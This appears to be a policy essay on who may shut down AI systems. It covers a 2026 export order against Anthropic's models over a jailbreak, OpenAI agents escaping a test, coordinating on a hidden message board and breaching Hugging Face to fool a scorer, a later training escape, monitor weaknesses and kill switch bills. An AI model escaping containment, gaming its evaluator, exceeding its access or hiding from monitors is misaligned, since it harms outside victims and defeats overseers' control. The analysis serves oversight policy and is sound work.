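The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay answers that a skilled engineer can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

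Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government. Writing before the letter became public, he called the government's authority plausible and suggested that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That argument would support blocking those answers, but it would support blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate them from the rest.

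No court settled the dispute over the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it but dropped the case once access returned.

The department seems to have stretched its powers because it had no direct authority to order a company to repair a safeguard. As with the FAA's closure of El Paso's airspace, the available legal tool affected far more people than the danger required.

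### How serious the flaw was

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them too. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

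Anthropic then ran the comparison, and several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but many outside experts also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. More than 80 security leaders signed a letter against the shutdown. *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (Kachwala, 2026) reported that they included people at Nvidia and Adobe. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak made it possible to operate a "cyber weapon", but the government published no technical finding to support him.

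Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but they don't show what a determined attacker could have achieved by developing the method further. Anthropic said that the model behind Fable's safeguards could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. It also said that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities, but that it expected someone eventually would.

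An official could reasonably have worried about that. It is harder to explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Mythos users were already vetted and had fewer safeguards, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards gave officials little evidence about the risk from Mythos.

### The terms for lifting the controls

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable stayed blocked. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users by name. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights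 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned the next day. His letter cited three commitments from Anthropic, which Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion, lists in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. The firm notes that the exact terms remain secret.

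In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised government evaluators early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

Anthropic was able to build this fix in under three weeks, which reflects poorly on both sides. If Amodei did refuse on 12 June to repair the flaw, he refused something his company could do fairly quickly. But the government could also have set a deadline of a week or two for the repair and left the models running.

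The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the danger justified a worldwide shutdown.

Several of Anthropic's promises had little to do with the jailbreak. An official who can keep a product offline indefinitely, without saying what would end the restriction, can bargain for concessions that the original danger would not justify. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and said it did not create mandatory licensing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate voluntarily.

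### Who had to explain the decision

Lutnick's letter cited laws but gave no facts. The government did not publish it, and the public learned its wording from the press. Anthropic had no hearing beforehand, although its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The letter that ended the controls set no criteria for reimposing them and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal if the government reimposed them.

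On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evaluations the department had relied on, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether it had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before the department can control an emerging technology.

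Kessler answered some of this at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said there had been no interagency review because an "is informed" letter didn't need one. That describes the bureau's usual practice but doesn't obviously answer the objection about the 2018 Act. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI.

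Most of the people harmed by the shutdown had no part in the dispute. Customers lost a product without warning, and Legion told the court that losing access was threatening its survival as a business. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments had been using Mythos to check critical systems. It also points out the inconsistency of making Anthropic cut off American allies a week after Trump signed a memorandum saying that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on.

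Anthropic suffered too, since the shutdown came weeks after it had filed to sell shares to the public.

### Authority in the hands of a department

Two days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, based on an outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism. A developer has strong commercial reasons to call a flaw minor, particularly three days after a launch. A government department doesn't share those reasons, and it can use intelligence that a company never sees. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns, so Lutnick may not have been relying only on Amazon's word.

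Officials also can't always wait for proof or explain themselves in public, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers use it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, accepts part of this defence in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He had reason to resent the shutdown, since his engineers had used an earlier version of Mythos to fix 271 bugs in a single Firefox release, but he was inclined to believe the people who had seen the secret briefings. He objected that the government had no published threshold for acting, made no written finding and gave nobody a way to contest the decision.

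Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and said it rested on disputed technical facts and clashes of personality. Rasser was most troubled that it originated in a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, which officials had acted on without any independent check that the public could see. He thought the outcome had depended on which chief executive could call which secretary directly.

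The lack of a standard also made it difficult to rule out a grudge. The Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions. Sacks denied any connection. OpenAI also limited the release of its new model that month at the government's request, which suggests that officials weren't worried only about Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties after it had launched. If officials had published their criteria beforehand, they could have pointed to them when people accused them of retaliation.

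The government has good reason to keep the details of a jailbreak secret from the public, but not from the developer, who needs them to fix it. It can also publish its threshold in advance, as the FAA does for rockets, without revealing those details. Urgency might excuse a hurried decision on a Friday evening, but not 18 days without a written explanation. Rasser proposes that an independent agency check an emergency claim within 72 hours and issue a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. For a narrow jailbreak, he would normally require only a repair and closer monitoring.

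His proposal would also separate jobs that the Commerce Department combined. Lutnick gave the order and decided when to lift it. The evaluators at CAISI worked in his department, and their leaders could lose their jobs if they displeased him. Rasser puts the centre's staff at roughly 30. Under those conditions, a department could reasonably have the power to pause a model for a few days, but someone outside it should have to approve anything longer or harder to reverse.

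Export licensing would be a poor way to stop a rogue AI. The June order worked because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed, and even then the shutdown took more than four hours. A system that had copied itself onto other people's machines would ignore the licence requirement. If it attacked American targets from American computers, there might be no export for the department to control.

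## How OpenAI stopped its own agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI could stop them without anyone else's permission. It began stopping them on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. As far as the public record shows, no government official took part in the decision.

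### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do, but tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also contributed.

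Agents were getting around both restrictions by May. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared server as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the tests and found the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

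Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server on 4 July. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

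### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents regained internet access on 8 July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later investigated what they did, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of those agents, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, took part in the attack.

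Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents refused to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests, so probably nobody read those objections until afterwards.

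Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it. Many of the agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### From the alert to the shutdown

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used those credentials to keep the tool from detecting their activity, but the delay gave them a chance to try.

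On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down everything that used the research model's family, but it found another version and shut that down on 29 July. The company took ten days to find every version running on its own systems. It encrypted the weights and restricted access to them, so it could still study the model.

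OpenAI's technical report is vague about who made the main decisions:

| Date | Decision | Who made it, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the tests continue after an alert | On-call response staff advised it |
| 7 July | Restart the tests | Not stated |
| 19 July | Begin stopping the tests | Incident responders |
| 20 July | Block the test across the company | Not stated |
| 25 July | Stop all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | Not stated |

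Responders evidently had the authority to stop a test. Executives probably decided to shut down the model itself, since they were getting regular reports, but OpenAI doesn't say so. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. On 21 July OpenAI said it was briefing the committee regularly, but not when the briefings had begun. According to the technical report, OpenAI still has to clarify "decision rights", including who may stop activity and who may approve restarting it.

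There is just as little evidence of when OpenAI told the government. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, the victim had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its agent was responsible. OpenAI's account of its response describes contacts with Hugging Face and a software supplier, but not with any government.

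### The August and September pauses

In August OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August. The company said the work had come at "significant cost", but did not say who had ordered the pause.

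On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained in a letter that the company had released it while admitting that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. About a week later, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

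On 20 September, another research model escaped during training, gaining limited internet access and contacting an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI itself linked the pause to the escape. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest AI models*, noted that the pause came hours after the company had disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer.

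Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, a judgment it made itself. It restarted training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had described separate weaknesses found in a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

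### Shutdown without waiting for a person

Under OpenAI's new rules, the staff on duty have 30 minutes after receiving a serious alert to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It aims to send such alerts within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour of that point. This rule would probably have stopped the tests on 27 June, because the staff had found real misbehaviour and could not have shown that the alert was false.

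OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and has since built part of a system for this. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that gives research jobs permission to run. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it checks that Control Room still permits the job. A second model monitors the training of advanced models and can signal Control Room to stop a job, which ends all output within 35 seconds.

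If Control Room fails or someone attacks it, every advanced research model stops until Control Room is working again. OpenAI built it for research, where the company's own staff bear most of the inconvenience of an unnecessary stop.

Automatic shutdown still depends on detection. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had already studied the incident and improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the next incident will be a harder test. Axios reports that across 10 trials, Anthropic's monitors never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

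When the process is automated, whoever sets the trigger makes the decision, as with rockets. OpenAI has not yet identified the people who made the slower decisions in July.

### The Medicare portal and the duty to tell

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

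At least ten days therefore passed between discovery and notice, and more than two months between access and notice. Before the notice, an Australian minister with legal authority to stop the agent would have had little reason to use it. Parliament could question the company afterwards, but by October it was too late to stop access that had happened in June.

In July OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" of its models using exposed credentials for accounts on other services. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The later count covers more kinds of activity and a longer review, so it doesn't prove that the July statement was misleading. But OpenAI had barely started its review when it gave the public the first estimate of the problem.

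American officials also sought answers. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing on 31 July. On 4 August, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records because it might have broken the law. When members of Congress sent written questions, OpenAI referred them to material including its blog post and METR's investigation, according to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. CyberScoop reported that Hawley accused the company of withholding important details from its technical report.

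### Should developers hold the authority?

OpenAI had knowledge and controls that nobody else had. On 16 July, even a president with complete authority to shut down the agents would not have known which company to call. Once OpenAI understood the problem, its staff could stop the tests without a court order and knew how to preserve the evidence. Pausing a test also does little harm to anyone outside the company, so there is no good reason to make an engineer wait for an official's approval.

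But OpenAI had the same controls in June. Its late detection weakens the claim that the people closest to a system will notice danger first, because Hugging Face, which the agents affected, noticed before OpenAI did. The delay doesn't prove that someone else should have been in charge, since an outside officer reading the same alerts might have missed the danger too.

A government office that received reports from both companies might have connected them sooner. Hugging Face's evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had known since 5 July that someone had compromised one of its own servers. Neither company had to give its evidence to anyone who could compare the two.

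There is no public evidence that commercial pressure influenced the decision on 27 June, and staff may have misread a strange event. But the pressure is real, because a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. That is presumably why Altman wanted them to pause too. Blumenthal argued that OpenAI was putting performance and profit ahead of safety when it released Astra. In its defence, the company stopped training twice and shelved a model without a government order, at considerable cost.

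However, OpenAI was already under public scrutiny at the time of both pauses, so they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to an incident known only to its staff. Blumenthal's letter cites an OpenAI employee who told Time that related incidents had been happening internally for a while.

The outside check was also limited. Blumenthal's letter, citing the New York Times, said that OpenAI had given the auditors only one week of data. METR described somewhat broader access. OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. But it could redact non-public information from their report, and its own response to the incident was outside their scope. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the technical findings while working for OpenAI's lawyers.

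METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in drafting the report, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about future invitations. The Decoder reported that, weeks before publishing the report, METR had urged companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings.

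The restart on 7 July was probably the most damaging decision in the incident. OpenAI had just found that someone had taken over one of its servers, and it resumed the tests two days later without fully understanding how the agents had been using that server. Developers' staff should keep the power to stop a system immediately, since asking permission would only slow them down. Restarting after a serious breach is different because there is usually time for an outsider to examine the evidence, and the developer has the most to gain from deciding that the problem is over.

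## Bills that would name an official to shut down AI

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down its own system. The sponsors cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass it, but the bill's wording might not have let the Secretary act against the agents responsible.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI kill switch bill in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The bill's drafters must therefore have had other dangers in mind.

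The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* lists at least 11 cosponsors as of early October, including two Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but with more influence in the House. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats, who will control the chamber in January, have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

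### Which companies and systems the bill covers

An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system or a product built on one, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer AI only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

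The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

Lieu has said that the current version of the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, gives his reason: "you can't really work with the companies to fix their models" once they are on the internet. He is right that this is difficult, but the bill would not cover the models that are hardest to recall.

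The bill has no exemption for military systems, and it would require every covered company to keep the ability to stop its own systems. That duty seems to cover copies that the Pentagon has deployed. If it does, the bill would require the kind of off switch that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

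- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. This isn't limited to the AI, so an employee who blocked a shutdown could also trigger the power.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
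- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires harm. The Secretary could not act on a prediction alone, but the other three kinds could occur well before anyone was hurt.

### From the order to the appeal

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies, but neither could veto it. The Secretary would not have to consult the Pentagon, even about a model that troops were using.

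The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could block particular accounts, end all access, stop the model from producing answers or shut it down completely. CISA would also have to consider making companies prepare graduated measures, including slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. That last measure would be important to a hospital that relied on the system. But the Secretary would not have to try a mild measure first if the incident justified a severe one.

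Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model weights and the records of the system's activity, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. CISA would then check that the company had complied, inspecting the site if necessary. The bill does not require the company to protect the preserved weights from theft.

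A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. That court deferred to the government on national security in Anthropic's case, so it might not be sympathetic to a company's appeal.

The bill gives customers no such right of appeal. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. That is a strange omission after June, when Anthropic waited 18 days without written reasons. The Secretary would have to report every order to Congress and explain the determination behind it, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

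Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, the larger fine would be about 15 times its daily income from the technology. A company earning tens of billions of dollars a year could afford to keep defying the order for some time. Homeland Security would also have to hold a hearing before fining anyone, so in an emergency it would probably be better for the Attorney General to ask a court to enforce the order.

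### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face attack

If the bill had been law in July 2026, it would probably have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. Under the posted text, a system counts because of its computing cost alone, and the model probably cost enough to develop. The company must also offer such systems to third parties, and OpenAI very likely met that condition by selling access to other expensive models. Broadband Breakfast applies the condition to the systems themselves, which would exclude an unreleased model.

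OpenAI's lawyers could reply that all three conditions for a company refer to the same technology, so the model that misbehaved must meet all of them. On that reading, the law would not cover a commercial model until the year after it had earned $500 million, and Congress probably would not want a law about the most powerful systems to exempt the newest ones.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. OpenAI said the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation", so on the simplest reading it would not count.

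The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had escaped, and that another company's servers were not part of the test. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. Although the government's reading better fits the purpose of the exclusion, OpenAI's is closer to the bill's wording.

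The Secretary could have issued an order, but a court might well have overturned it. OpenAI would have had to obey the order until a court suspended or overturned it.

CISA probably couldn't fix this by itself, so Congress would have to change the exclusion. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would write rules on which incidents were covered, but the posted text lets it update only the definitions of covered companies and technology. Congress shouldn't remove the exclusion entirely, because developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose in tests and might test less if every bad result could bring a federal order. Instead, the exclusion could end when a system affects computers outside the test.

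Timing would have been a problem even with better wording, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had recognised an incident on 27 June, when staff found the agents' message board, its report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. If the clock had started on 20 July, when responders found the Hugging Face credentials, the report would have been due on 4 August, after OpenAI had shut down the last version of the model.

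An order would have been most useful between 20 and 29 July, while OpenAI was still finding versions of the model on its own systems, because CISA could have checked whether the company had missed any. The bill wouldn't have affected the restart on 7 July, since it doesn't require anyone outside a company to approve a restart.

### Leaving the switch with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants a law that requires a kill switch but lets the company decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September. This required unanimous consent, so Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky was able to block it alone.

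Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy rejected the idea because it could cause more delay. On 24 September Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Kean's bill is separate from Lieu's.

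Paul's objection applies less to Lieu's bill, because its cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most medical software. But a prescription program built on a covered model could still stop working if the Secretary shut that model down.

Kennedy's approach would prevent a federal official from abusing the switch. But a law that only required a switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because OpenAI already had the means to stop its agents and its on-call staff advised against doing so.

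### California, Britain and Europe

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September meant to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues count it among recent proposals to require one. An executive order directs state agencies, so forcing companies to install a switch would normally take a new law. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully.

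Congress could also limit what California does next. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws offering more protection than the federal law. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, though a company might then have to answer to two governments during the same emergency.

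In September the British government rejected a proposed kill switch amendment, so ministers would have to rely on other powers to stop an AI system.

The European Union has gone further by giving the European Commission the power, under Article 93 of its AI Act, to require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

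But this power mainly covers what companies may sell in Europe, so a model withdrawn from that market could keep running in Texas. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might have missed the Hugging Face attack for much the same reason as Lieu's bill.

The voluntary White House accord of September gives no official the legal power to order a shutdown. Trump's executive order of 2 June only asks companies to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. An evaluator could find a serious danger in that time and still have no power to stop the release.

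### Is a cabinet secretary the right person?

Lieu's bill clearly specifies who would use a kill switch, the first question that Klaassen and Frazier raise, but it is less clear about what the switch would shut off and when. A single model may serve thousands of businesses, and an order aimed at one agent could cut them all off. The Secretary could suspend just one account or pattern of use, but only if someone had identified the one at fault.

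It may be unclear when the Secretary could order a shutdown. Two competent engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether a system had concealed an "intention" or merely given an incomplete answer, and the bill does not require an independent expert to settle the question. The Secretary would also face pressure from a frightened public. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused.

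The Commerce Department lifted the June order against Anthropic in return for promises that went well beyond the original flaw, which shows how an official could misuse such a power. A Homeland Security Secretary could do something similar under Lieu's bill, because three of its four triggers require no harm and the Secretary would hear the first appeal against his or her own order. Adding the independent 72-hour check that Rasser proposes would remove much of this risk without slowing the first response.

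Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. This is his best argument, because the June order showed that officials who lack a suitable power will stretch one meant for something else. A law with stated triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court is better than an export letter. But the bill doesn't restrict the Commerce Department's existing powers, so a future secretary could still use export controls to avoid the new safeguards.

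Supporters of the bill also deny that it would hold back American AI. One, quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers in higher-stakes markets. This is plausible for a company selling to hospitals or banks, which would want to know that the seller could stop a failing system. It is a weaker argument for a law, since a company that expected to win customers this way would have a reason to build a shutdown switch even without a legal requirement.

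A legal duty to have an off switch could also make people feel safer than they are. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A company locked out this way could not obey the Secretary's order to shut the AI down, however large the fine.

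The bill would require companies to keep a working shutdown switch, which would help with simpler failures. But it doesn't require them to test the switch against a system that is trying to defeat it, and it doesn't require drills like the ones NORAD held after 2001. CISA's published standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary.

Even so, a civilian official is a sensible choice for this power. A court would usually be slower, a military commander would face legal limits inside the United States, and a developer has commercial reasons to keep the system running. The Secretary can also consult hospitals and utilities before shutting down a system they need. These arguments are strongest for a pause of a few days, when a mistake is still fairly easy to reverse.

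### What an order could not reach

Feldgoise and colleagues write that before giving an order, an official would have to find out where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that measure and how to contact them. Blocking an internet address or a customer's access might be enough to stop a criminal who was using a commercial model. Stopping an agent that had escaped without its operator's knowledge might require several broader measures at once and coordination among more people.

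Lieu's bill applies only to covered companies. A cloud provider that sold access to a covered model might qualify, but one that only rented out machines probably would not. In Brown's hypothetical case, the mid-sized firm running the agent would probably earn too little to be covered. The developer might earn enough, but it doesn't control the agent, so the agent would keep running even if the Secretary sent the developer a lawful order.

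An agent that had copied itself onto strangers' computers would be even harder to reach. The bill lets Homeland Security investigate abroad where other laws allow, but does not let it switch off a foreign computer.

The bill also does not authorise physical force. CISA's inspectors could visit a site to check whether a company had obeyed, but they could not seize the computers or cut the power, and the armed forces would have no role. If a company refused to stop a dangerous system, the Secretary's only remedies would be fines and a lawsuit.

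## Cutting power to a data centre, or seizing it

No American official has clear legal power to cut off a data centre's electricity because of what its computers are doing. If the people running a rogue AI system couldn't or wouldn't stop it, the government would probably need a court order, and the system might copy itself elsewhere before a judge signed one. Police could enter the building with a warrant, but federal troops could take part only in limited circumstances.

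### An agent that its developer cannot switch off

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderate danger for their hypothetical case, partly because officials facing the end of civilisation might disregard the law. In the case, a mid-sized firm's AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, takes money from them as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out.

The developer can't stop the agent, and the firm doesn't know that anything is wrong. That leaves the colocation operator, which could disconnect one customer's machines and leave everyone else's running, so an official should probably telephone the operator first. But the operator would have to cut off a customer at the request of a caller it doesn't know, and might be sued if the caller was mistaken.

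*Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies find reasons to dismiss warning signs because they don't want to turn off a source of revenue. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that companies do sometimes stop, but a firm whose agent was bringing in consulting fees might be slow to ask where the money came from.

### Why the computers might keep running

The white paper lists five reasons an order to cut power could fail. They include the difficulty of finding where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

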